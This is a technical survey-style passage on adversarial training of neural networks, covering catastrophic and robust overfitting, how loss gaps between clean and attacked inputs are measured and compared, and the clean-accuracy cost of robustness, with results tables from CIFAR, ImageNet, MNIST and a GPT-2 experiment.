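Adversarial training with a one-step attack can produce gradient masking, as Qin and colleagues found. It is attractive because it is fast. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), Lin, Yu and Liu report that a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 11 seconds with FGSM and 59 seconds with ten-step PGD. But partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to near zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, which *Fast is better than free* (2020)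 named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack and not to the training images, so the collapse happens on test images as well.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. With 0–1 loss, the gap under PGD therefore rose from 0.29 to 0.69.

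Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy improved.

The training loss did not reveal the collapse in robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but the network lost about three quarters of its accuracy under PGD. Three-step PGD, a weak multi-step attack, did not reveal the collapse either. Accuracy under it rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD.

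Low losses on individual attacked training images do not show that a network is robust. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that most attacked images had losses between 1 and 3.5 early in one-step training, and that the number with losses below 0.5 grew until the collapse. Comparing FGSM with PGD is more informative. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), the distance between a network's logits on FGSM images and on PGD images grew rapidly at the collapse, but stayed stable in a network trained with PGD.

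Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse or prevents it at small budgets. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 46% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 but 0% at 12/255. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including adaptive step sizes and penalties on unusual examples. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them.

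### Negative measured gaps

A one-step attack can overshoot a peak in the loss and end at a lower loss than it started with. Suppose that changing one input value by δ changes the loss by $\delta - 10\delta^2$. The slope at the original input is 1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.2 raises the input value by 0.2, and the measured gap is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The exact gap is 0.025, at δ = 0.05, and PGD with steps of 0.05 would find it.

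*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tracked the ratio of adversarial to clean loss during training on MNIST. With multi-step training, the ratio rose and levelled off. With one-step training, it rose, then fell quickly, and after about 2,000 training updates it dropped below 1, which means the average measured gap was negative. The one-step network had learned to disable attacks generated with its own weights, but it was becoming more vulnerable to other perturbations. As the ratio began to fall, the network's loss started to rise on FGSM images made with a separate, normally trained network.

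Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual images. They call an attacked training image an "abnormal adversarial example" if the attack step lowers its loss. In a run with a budget of 16/255, the number of abnormal examples rose 19-fold in the epoch when catastrophic overfitting began, and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next epoch. A few were present before the collapse, so they can serve as an early warning. But some also appeared in multi-step adversarial training, so their presence alone does not mean a collapse is coming.

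Lin and colleagues call an adversarial example abnormal when its final loss is lower than the loss at the attack's random starting point, so an abnormal example can still have a positive loss gap. Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.5, the random start raises the loss to 0.7, and the attack step lowers it to 0.6. The example is abnormal, but its gap measured from the clean loss is +0.1.

Removing abnormal examples from training only delayed the collapse. Lin and colleagues then added a penalty based on the number of abnormal examples and on how much the attack changed their losses and logits. The penalty raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 0% to 23.9%, compared with 29.3% for ten-step adversarial training. When the penalty left out the change in logits, robust accuracy was still 0%.

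### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random noise is usually far less harmful than an attack of the same size, as in the earlier linear example with 100 features. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) made a similar comparison for image networks, using wrong predictions instead of loss. It tried up to 700,000 random perturbations on each image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. Adversarial attacks still fooled a ResNet-50 on many more images than the random perturbations did, except at large budgets.

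Rossolini also tested noise biased slightly towards a perturbation found by an attack. Each sample was Gaussian noise plus a push of strength κ in the attack's direction, and the sum was then rescaled to the size of the attack's perturbation. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so the noise has a length of about 390 before rescaling, and a push of 19 is about 5% of that. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 at 8/255, and its last column gives the κ needed for a quarter of the noise samples to cause an error.

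| Attack | Success rate of attack | Error rate with leaning noise (κ ≈ 19) | κ for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD fooled the network on every image, but the perturbations it found were unusually isolated. FGSM succeeded less often, but noise near its perturbations caused errors more than four times as often as noise near PGD's. A stronger attack therefore estimates adversarial variance better but can be worse at predicting the effects of noise.

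For noise η, the corresponding measure is the average increase in loss, $\mathbb{E}_\eta[\mathcal{L}(x+\eta)] - \mathcal{L}(x)$. If the noise stays within the attacker's budget, this average cannot exceed the exact adversarial variance. Wang and colleagues argue that an average over noise is more appropriate when no one is choosing the perturbation, such as when a medical scanner adds random noise to an image.

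### A measurement protocol

Using the same attack on two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose the exact gaps are 0.50 and 0.80, but the attack finds 0.45 on the first model and only 0.40 on the second. The more vulnerable model then appears more robust. To make the values comparable, an evaluator can take the following steps:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same held-out images, loss function, norm and budget for both models. Turn off any randomness used only in training, and make sure that stored normalisation statistics match the weights. Pan's averaged weights performed at chance level until he recalculated these statistics.
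2. **Put the logits on a comparable scale.** If the loss is cross-entropy, calibrate each model's temperature on separate held-out images.
3. **Run several strong attacks.** A reasonable start is the PGD attack that Lin and colleagues used for evaluation, with 50 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget and 10 random restarts. Add an attack on a scale-free loss such as DLR, and a gradient-free attack. Too few steps, a poor step size and the wrong loss are common causes of overestimated robustness, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.
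4. **Keep the highest loss for each image.** Compare every step, restart and attack, and include the unmodified image, so that no gap is negative. An attack that stops once the prediction is wrong is suitable for robust accuracy but can underestimate the loss gap. Record separately how often PGD ended below the clean loss, since this can reveal masking.
5. **Check that the search has converged.** Double the steps and restarts until the average gap barely changes for either model. Then try larger budgets and transfer attacks. If any check raises the gap at the original budget, include that attack for both models.
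6. **Compare the models image by image.** Fix the random seeds so that both models face the same starting perturbations. Subtract one model's gap from the other's on each image, and report the average difference with its standard error.
7. **Report the bounds and the context.** Give the attack settings, clean loss, clean accuracy and robust accuracy with each gap. Where certified upper bounds are available, one model has a provably larger average gap on these images if its lower bound exceeds the other model's upper bound.

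## Comparing standard and adversarial training on held-out data

A smaller loss gap on the same held-out data means that an attack raises a network's average loss by less. The network's loss under attack may still be no lower, because adversarial loss is clean loss plus the gap, and adversarial training can raise clean loss.

### When a smaller gap means a lower adversarial loss

Replacing standard training with adversarial training lowers adversarial loss only if the gap falls by more than clean loss rises. Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on three networks:

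| Network | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

Network C has the smallest gap but the highest adversarial loss. Network B has a lower adversarial loss than Network A, because its gap is 0.50 smaller and its clean loss is only 0.30 higher. If one network has a smaller gap than another and its clean loss is no higher, its adversarial loss must be lower.

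### Loss variation at increasing training strength

The most complete published measurements of the gap on test images come from Wen and colleagues, who trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with L-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. During training, they ran PGD for ten steps of size 2/255 from a random start. The table adds the rest of their results to the CIFAR-10 averages given earlier, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

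| Dataset | Test budget | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.027 (0.099) | 0.024 (0.078) | 0.022 (0.059) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.059 (0.164) | 0.048 (0.134) | 0.044 (0.110) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.134 (0.249) | 0.101 (0.214) | 0.089 (0.182) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 0.055 (0.128) | 0.043 (0.104) | 0.038 (0.089) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.107 (0.214) | 0.084 (0.180) | 0.073 (0.157) |
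| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.187 (0.295) | 0.156 (0.271) | 0.136 (0.249) |

Both the average and the spread fell with each increase in training strength, and the average fell most between 4/255 and 8/255. All three networks had adversarial training, so the table shows the effect of strengthening adversarial training, not of using it in place of standard training.

On both datasets, clean test loss tended to fall as training strength rose, so higher clean loss does not explain the smaller gaps. The loss fell even though the networks misclassified more test images, because their wrong answers became less confident and cross-entropy penalises confident errors much more heavily. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, clean test loss did not fall in this way.

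Adversarially trained networks may have a smaller gap partly because they are less confident, since scaling down a network's logits shrinks the gap without changing any prediction. Wen and colleagues found that the margins of test images became more concentrated around zero as adversarial training got stronger. But accuracy under attack also rose, and rescaling the logits alone could not have caused that.

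### A direct comparison in a language model

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured the loss gap after both standard and adversarial training. Seven copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, started from the same weights and continued training on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had standard training, and the other six minimised a weighted average of clean and adversarial loss.

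An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so the attack instead altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It used ten PGD steps, with an L2 budget set as a share of the average length of an embedding. On held-out text, the gap was 1.642 for the model with standard training. The other six gaps were much smaller:

| Training budget | Weight of 0.2 on adversarial loss | Weight of 0.5 on adversarial loss |
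|---|---|---|
| 5% of embedding length | 0.655 | 0.494 |
| 7.5% | 0.556 | 0.413 |
| 10% | 0.495 | 0.362 |

The gap fell with each increase in the budget or the weight. The model with the smallest gap also had lower adversarial loss than the model with standard training, unless its clean loss had risen by more than 1.28. Such a rise would mean the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by a factor of 3.6. That is unlikely, because the model still chose the right name in 99.4% of sentences testing whether it could tell who had received something.

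The models did get worse at another task, which was to complete a sentence about an event that began in a certain year with a later end year. Elimadi scored this by subtracting the probability of years that were not later from the probability of later years. The score was 0.671 after standard training and 0.442 in the model with the smallest gap, and it fell steadily across the seven models as the gap shrank.

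To guard against gradient masking, Elimadi accepted an adversarially trained model only if its losses under one-step and ten-step attacks differed by at most 0.10. Four of the six models passed. The check can catch a model that resists only the one-step attack, but not one whose gradients make both attacks ineffective.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of several reference models with standard training. One reference was the best standard model on the dataset, whatever its architecture. Another was a standard model with the same architecture or, where no figure existed, a closely related architecture. The table shows the adversarially trained models' average shortfall in percentage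 points.

| Dataset and budget | Against the best standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, the apparent drop in held-out performance from adversarial training shrinks by more than a third when both models use the same architecture. The best standard models use stronger architectures, so the larger drop reflects both adversarial training and network design.

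Even the matched figures do not come from a controlled experiment, because Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published papers and model collections whose training methods differed. About half of the matches use a related architecture, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of a WideResNet-70-16. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group were trained on extra data, which probably makes the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

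*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports results for ResNet-50 networks that differed in the L2 budget of their training attack. Clean test accuracy was 95.25% with standard training, 92.77% with a budget of 0.25 and 81.62% with a budget of 1.0.

The accuracy gap cannot exceed a network's clean accuracy, so less accurate networks have a smaller maximum gap. The least accurate CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's L-infinity group has a clean accuracy of about 45%. Even if an attack made it misclassify every image, its gap would be less than half that of RobustBench's standard model, whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0%.

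One explanation for the cost is that adversarial training can discourage a network from learning useful features. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, analyse a simplified dataset in which each class has two features. In 60% of images both features are present, and each of the remaining images has only one. Suppose a network has learned one feature and could now learn the other:

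1. In standard training, the new feature always helps. It allows the network to recognise the 20% of images that contain only that feature, and it does no harm on the rest.
2. In adversarial training, the weights for the new feature are fragile at first, so they give the attacker another way to mislead the network.
3. In a numerical example from the paper, the true-class probability under attack rises from 0 to 0.20 on images that have only the new feature. On images with both features, it falls from 0.52 to 0.21.
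4. Averaged over all images, the loss on the 60% outweighs the gain on the 20%, and the true-class probability under attack falls by about 0.15. Adversarial training therefore has no incentive to learn the feature.

The network then fails on clean images that contain only the missing feature. The analysis assumes that the network cannot memorise such images, so it explains at most part of the drop in clean accuracy.

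Adversarial training also lowers confidence in correct answers. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that a variety of adversarially trained models were much less overconfident than standard ones, even on clean images. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), a standard network's average confidence was 100.00% on clean images it classified correctly and 97.89% on attacked images it got wrong. For a network trained with PGD, the figures were 56.58% and 75.00%.

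Given these confidences, the PGD-trained network's average loss on correctly classified clean images was at least 0.57, while the standard network's was close to zero. When an attack succeeded, the true class could receive at most the probability not assigned to the predicted class, so the average loss was at least 3.86 for the standard network and 1.39 for the PGD-trained one. Adversarial training can therefore narrow the gap between adversarial and clean loss both by raising the loss on correct answers and by making errors under attack less confident. The PGD-trained network was also more robust, with 40.35% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 0% for the standard network.

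### Accuracy gaps and internal representations

A network's accuracy can stay high under attack even when its internal representation of the image changes a great deal. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared changes in accuracy with changes in representation in 48 small networks. Each had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and was trained for 50 epochs on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three training methods, five budgets and three random seeds.

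All the attacks took a single step along the gradient $g$ but scaled it differently. FGSM moved every pixel by ε. The L2 attack used $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and the attack that Ismalej and colleagues label L-infinity used $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_\infty$. It moves only the pixel with the steepest slope by the full ε and the others by less, so it leaves most of an L-infinity budget unused. At ε = 8/255, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for FGSM. It lowered the standard networks' accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM.

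To measure changes in representation, they recorded the 64 values in the last hidden layer for 1,000 test images, before and after each attack. A method called M-PHATE converted these values into points in three dimensions, and they computed three quantities from the points:

- **Displacement** is the average distance that an attack moves a point, divided by the median distance between clean points.
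- **Neighbour recovery** is the share of attacked points whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean points.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** measures how far the whole set of attacked points differs from the clean set.

When each network faced the attack used in its own training, L-infinity training gave the smallest accuracy gap. At the largest budget, its gap was 17.3 points, compared with 32.6 for FGSM training and 39.8 for L2 training. But L-infinity training did worst on the measures of representation. Averaged over all three attacks at the largest budget, it had the largest displacement of any kind of adversarial training (0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.30). FGSM training did best on both measures. The discrepancy measure gave similar results.

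The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of attacks. The accuracy comparison gave L-infinity training a much easier test, whereas the displacement average used the same three attacks for every network. The full results at the largest budget, which is 32/255 for FGSM and L-infinity and 2.0 for L2, show the difference:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gap under FGSM | Gap under L2 attack | Gap under L-infinity attack |
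|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 |
| L2 | 89.7% | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 |
| L-infinity | 91.4% | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 |

Under any one attack, L-infinity training has the largest gap of the three kinds of adversarial training, which agrees with the displacement results. The two measures also agree when each network faces its own training attack, but L-infinity training then looks better than FGSM training, with a displacement of 0.133 compared with 0.206.

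The accuracy gap and displacement give different estimates of how much a defence helps. Under FGSM at the largest budget, L-infinity training reduced the accuracy gap by 16% and displacement by 28% relative to standard training, while FGSM training reduced them by 62% and 50%. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses a class boundary, whereas displacement also includes movements that leave the prediction unchanged.

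Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small networks, a simple dataset and one-step attacks, and that most of their results concern a single layer. They compared gaps in accuracy rather than cross-entropy. Adversarial training also mostly did not reduce clean accuracy in their networks, probably because there were so few training images that mild attacks helped the networks generalise.

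### The critical attack strength

Adversarial training gives almost the same network as standard training when the attack budget is small enough. *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) gives a way to estimate where the two begin to diverge. It starts with linear regression on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, under an L2 attack. Because the data are limited, the estimated weights contain an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Adversarial training changes the weights by less than this error if the attack budget is much smaller than $\sqrt{d/n}$, and gives clearly different weights if the budget is much larger. With 10 input values and 1,000 examples, the transition occurs at a budget on the order of 0.1.

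Comparing the weights of deep networks in this way is impractical, so they compared losses instead:

1. Train a network by standard training and measure its clean loss on test images.
2. Adversarially train networks with a range of budgets and record each one's final adversarial loss on the training images.
3. Find the largest budget at which this training loss is no higher than the clean test loss from step 1. This is the critical attack strength, ε*.

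After standard training, a model's loss is higher on test images than on training images. An attack that adds less than this difference to the training loss is minor compared with the error from limited data. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean loss after standard training was 0.076 on training images and 0.184 on test images. Adversarial training loss was 0.180 at a budget of 0.5/255, close to the clean test loss, and 0.215 at 1/255, so ε* was about 0.5/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is 16 times as large.

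Xing and colleagues found that the usual budgets also exceeded the critical strength, ε*, on other datasets. The critical strength was 1.0/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and the usual budget for both is 8/255. On MNIST, the critical strength was 48/255, and the usual budget is 0.3, or about 77/255.

Two further experiments supported the threshold. At a budget of 0.5/255, the adversarially trained network lay in the same low-loss region as the standard one, and a path of low-loss networks connected them. At 2/255 and 8/255, the adversarially trained network had moved away from that region. Catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training appeared only at budgets well above ε*, starting at 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

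A higher critical strength, ε*, does not mean that a network is more robust. When Xing and colleagues trained on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, ε* rose from 0.5/255 to 3.3/255. They attribute this partly to the larger difference between training and test loss when data are scarce, which makes the threshold easier to meet. They propose using ε* to diagnose adversarial training, not to choose its budget.

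The result matters for comparisons of the loss gap because adversarial training at 8/255 differs substantially from standard training. The two networks can differ in clean loss, confidence and learned features as well as in sensitivity to attack, all of which affect the gap.

### Should the gap rank training methods?

The main argument for ranking models by the gap is that it isolates the harm done by the attack, while adversarial loss alone also penalises a network for errors it would have made without the attack. The gap is also useful for language models, where robust accuracy is harder to interpret because many next tokens may be reasonable. In Elimadi's experiment, the gap ranked the models in the order expected from their training strength.

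A network can have a small gap because its clean accuracy is low. In the results of Ismalej and colleagues at the largest budget, the FGSM-trained networks had the smallest gap under the L-infinity attack, at 10.2 points, compared with 13.9 for L2 training. Accuracy under that attack was almost the same for both (75.6% for FGSM training and 75.8% for L2 training), so the FGSM-trained networks had a smaller gap only because their clean accuracy was nearly four points lower.

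Some researchers divide the gap by clean accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) proposes this ratio for fairer comparisons between models with different clean accuracies. For the RobustBench models described earlier, the ratio is 100% for standard training, 49% for the 2018 model and 21% for the first-place model. But it does not solve the problem in the MNIST example, where it is 12% for FGSM training and 15% for L2 training. A constant classifier would also still have a perfect score of zero.

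Reporting clean performance separately is safer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends it because a defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare. Bunzel also does not combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, because that would hide the trade-off between them.

Another objection is that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the two networks that differed so much in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 had similar losses and almost the same robust accuracy, 73% and 75%, at 0.1. Testing several budgets would have revealed the difference. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measures accuracy over a range of budgets and divides the average by the accuracy at the smallest one.

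The choice of attack can also change how methods rank by the gap. In the MNIST experiment, FGSM training had a smaller gap than L2 training under the FGSM attack but a larger one under the L2 attack. Each ranking is valid for a different threat. A ranking is therefore most convincing when it holds under several strong attacks and the method with the smaller gap does not have a higher clean loss. If its clean loss is higher, adversarial loss shows which method performs better under attack, and the choice depends on how often attacks are expected.

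## Differences between training data and held-out data

The gap between adversarial and clean loss can be much smaller on a network's training images than on held-out images, particularly after long adversarial training. Both losses are usually higher on held-out images, and the gap is wider there only if adversarial loss rises more than clean loss.

### How the two gaps are related

Let $C$ be clean loss, $A$ adversarial loss and $V = A - C$ the gap. Subtracting the training gap from the held-out gap and regrouping the terms gives

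$$V_{\text{held-out}} - V_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{held-out}} - A_{\text{train}})}_{\text{robust generalisation gap}} - \underbrace{(C_{\text{held-out}} - C_{\text{train}})}_{\text{clean generalisation gap}}.$$

The equation holds for any loss function and any attack, as long as the evaluator uses the same ones on the training and held-out data. If clean and adversarial loss are both higher by 2 on held-out data, the gap stays the same even though the network generalises badly.

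The losses in the next table are invented to show how the equation works.

| Training method | Data | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Training | 0.01 | 9.00 | 8.99 |
| Standard | Held-out | 0.25 | 10.00 | 9.75 |
| Adversarial | Training | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | Held-out | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

With standard training, adversarial loss rises by 1.00 from training data to held-out data and clean loss rises by 0.24, so the gap between them grows by 0.76. With adversarial training, the losses rise by 1.25 and 0.50, so the gap grows by 0.75. The two increases are almost equal, but the gap grows by a factor of only 1.08 in the standard network and by a factor of 4 in the adversarially trained one.

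Measuring the gap on training images would underestimate the held-out gap by 8% for the standard network and by 75% for the other network. The ratio of the two gaps can also mislead, because it makes the standard network look better even though its held-out gap is almost ten times as large. Reporting each network's clean and adversarial losses on training and held-out images avoids both problems.

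### Robust overfitting

In standard training, test accuracy usually doesn't get worse when training continues long after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this doesn't hold for adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

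Shortly after the first reduction, the network's robust test error dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. With 0–1 loss, the held-out gap therefore grew from 29.3 to 38.0 points.

Robustness declined in this way on every dataset that Rice and colleagues tried. The table compares the lowest robust test error at any epoch with the average over the last five epochs.

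| Dataset and budget | Robust test error | Clean test error | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 39.0% to 45.6% | 10.2% to 10.0% | 28.8 to 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.2% to 51.4% | 13.9% to 13.4% | 29.3 to 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 28.4% to 31.1% | 11.3% to 11.0% | 17.1 to 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.9% to 78.6% | 47.3% to 45.9% | 24.6 to 32.7 |
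| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.7% to 85.5% | 37.0% to 50.5% | 25.7 to 35.0 |

The ImageNet results come from a published network that they trained for longer, and its error varied widely between the final epochs.

Robust overfitting can also shrink the gap. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, robust test error rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but clean test error rose much more, from 15.7% to 33.9%. The accuracy gap fell from 37.9 to 24.3 points even though the network got worse on both clean and attacked images.

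The decline does not appear on the training images. *On robust overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) reports that after PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust error can be nearly zero on the training images and 44.19% on the test images. After standard training, clean error is nearly zero on the training images and only about 4% on the test images. A network with almost no robust error on its training images also has almost no gap between clean and robust accuracy there, because its clean error cannot exceed its robust error.

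Robust overfitting can be detected only on held-out images, whereas catastrophic overfitting, as Rice and colleagues point out, shows up on the training images under a stronger attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, the decline in held-out robustness was much milder with a training perturbation budget of 2/255 than with larger budgets of up to 8/255.

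The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and kept the PreActResNet-18 checkpoint that was most robust on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, close to the 46.7% they could have reached by choosing the best checkpoint on the test images.

No other method did better than early stopping when used alone and trained to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, finished with 48.8% error on adversarial test images, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, finished with 49.1%. Penalties on the size of the weights finished at 53.0% and 55.2%. Training on additional unlabelled images averaged 47.1%, with large swings between epochs, and reached 40.2% when combined with early stopping. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost robustness late in training.

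Early stopping also changed how researchers viewed earlier progress. A network trained with ordinary PGD and stopped early had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES, a result that also came from an early checkpoint.

### Gradients on training and test images

To first order, the loss gap is the budget times the average gradient norm, so it will differ between training and test images if the loss is steeper around one set than the other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and found that, after about 50 epochs, the average L1 norm of the gradient fell steadily on the training images but rose on the test images.

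On training images, the gradient norm eventually became independent of image size, even without adversarial training, but on test images it still increased with size, as described earlier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial steep gradients away from the training images.

They also measured the loss gap directly for the largest images. The gap on the training images fell during training and was much smaller than the gap on the test images. With little or no adversarial training, the test gap rose along with test cross-entropy. Stopping at the epoch with the lowest test cross-entropy made the networks considerably less vulnerable but reduced their clean accuracy somewhat.

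Growing confidence alone can produce part of this pattern. In the linear two-class model described earlier, the gradient's L1 norm is the probability of the wrong class times the L1 norm of the weights, which was 10. Suppose a training image has a margin of 2 and a test image a margin of −0.5. Doubling the weights leaves both predictions unchanged, but it lowers the gradient norm on the training image from 1.19 to 0.36 and raises it on the test image from 6.2 to 14.6. As noted earlier, growing confidence did not fully explain the pattern in the real networks.

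The attack in these experiments had a budget of about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. The loss surface may be flat at a training image but steep a little further away, so with a large budget a standard network can have a large gap on its training images too, as in the invented table.

### Why held-out robustness declines

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images, and these change whenever its weights change. Tian and Mao asked whether the attacked images become harder to learn from as training continues. They tested this at several checkpoints, or saved versions of the network:

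1. Use the saved network to attack every training and test image.
2. Train a new network from random initial weights on the attacked training images, using standard training with no further attack.
3. Measure the new network's error on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6% with images from checkpoint 80 and 23.89% with images from checkpoint 120. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. The increase coincided with the start of robust overfitting in the original network. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low throughout. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new network's test error.

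To explain the difficulty, Tian and Mao looked at how consistently an attack moves neighbouring images. Let $Q(x)$ be the result of attacking image $x$, and let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be two random shifts within the budget. They define the local dispersion of the attack as

$$\gamma(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\lVert Q(x+\rho) - Q(x+\rho')\rVert_2^2.$$

If dispersion is low, attacks on similar images end at similar points, so a new network can apply what it learned from an attacked training image to a similar test image. Dispersion rose during adversarial training on both CIFAR datasets. The perturbations became smaller on average, but their directions spread out. Tian and Mao suspect that the boundary between classes becomes more complicated as the network memorises attacked training images. Against a linear classifier, by contrast, all perturbations are perpendicular to the same flat boundary.

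They also prove an upper bound on the new network's generalisation gap. For $m$ training images, the two terms that depend on the attack are

$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\gamma]} + \frac{2\beta\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the new network's loss can change with its input. All attacked versions of an image lie within $\varepsilon$ of it in every input value, so the dispersion term can be at most twice the other one. For a fixed $\beta$, greater dispersion can therefore at most triple this part of the bound, while the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. The theory supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

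The experiments do not show whether dispersion of the perturbations causes overfitting or only results from it. Memorisation could make the decision boundary complicated, and the complicated boundary could then scatter the perturbations. The proof treats the attacked training and test images as samples from the same distribution, but the attacking network had already fitted the training images, so its attacks may alter them differently from test images. A new network could then do badly on the test images because of this mismatch, even if the attacked images were no harder to learn.

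Other explanations concern which training images the network fits. Tian and Mao point out that two of them appear to conflict, because one attributes robust overfitting to fitting images with a high adversarial loss and the other to fitting images with a low one. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) supports the second explanation, notes that robust overfitting appears when the training attack becomes stronger, and compares the losses of training images under weak and strong attacks. Remedies based on these explanations typically reduced robust test error by only a few points, which suggests to Tian and Mao that robust overfitting has several causes.

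*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares a network's most robust checkpoint with its last one and identifies test images that withstood the attack only at the earlier checkpoint. The final network still classified the clean versions correctly but had become very sensitive to small changes in them. In the paper's theoretical model, the network learns the feature that identifies the class but also memorises noise in the training images, and an attacker can exploit this memorised noise. Clean loss on such test images can stay low while adversarial loss rises, so the gap between the two losses grows.

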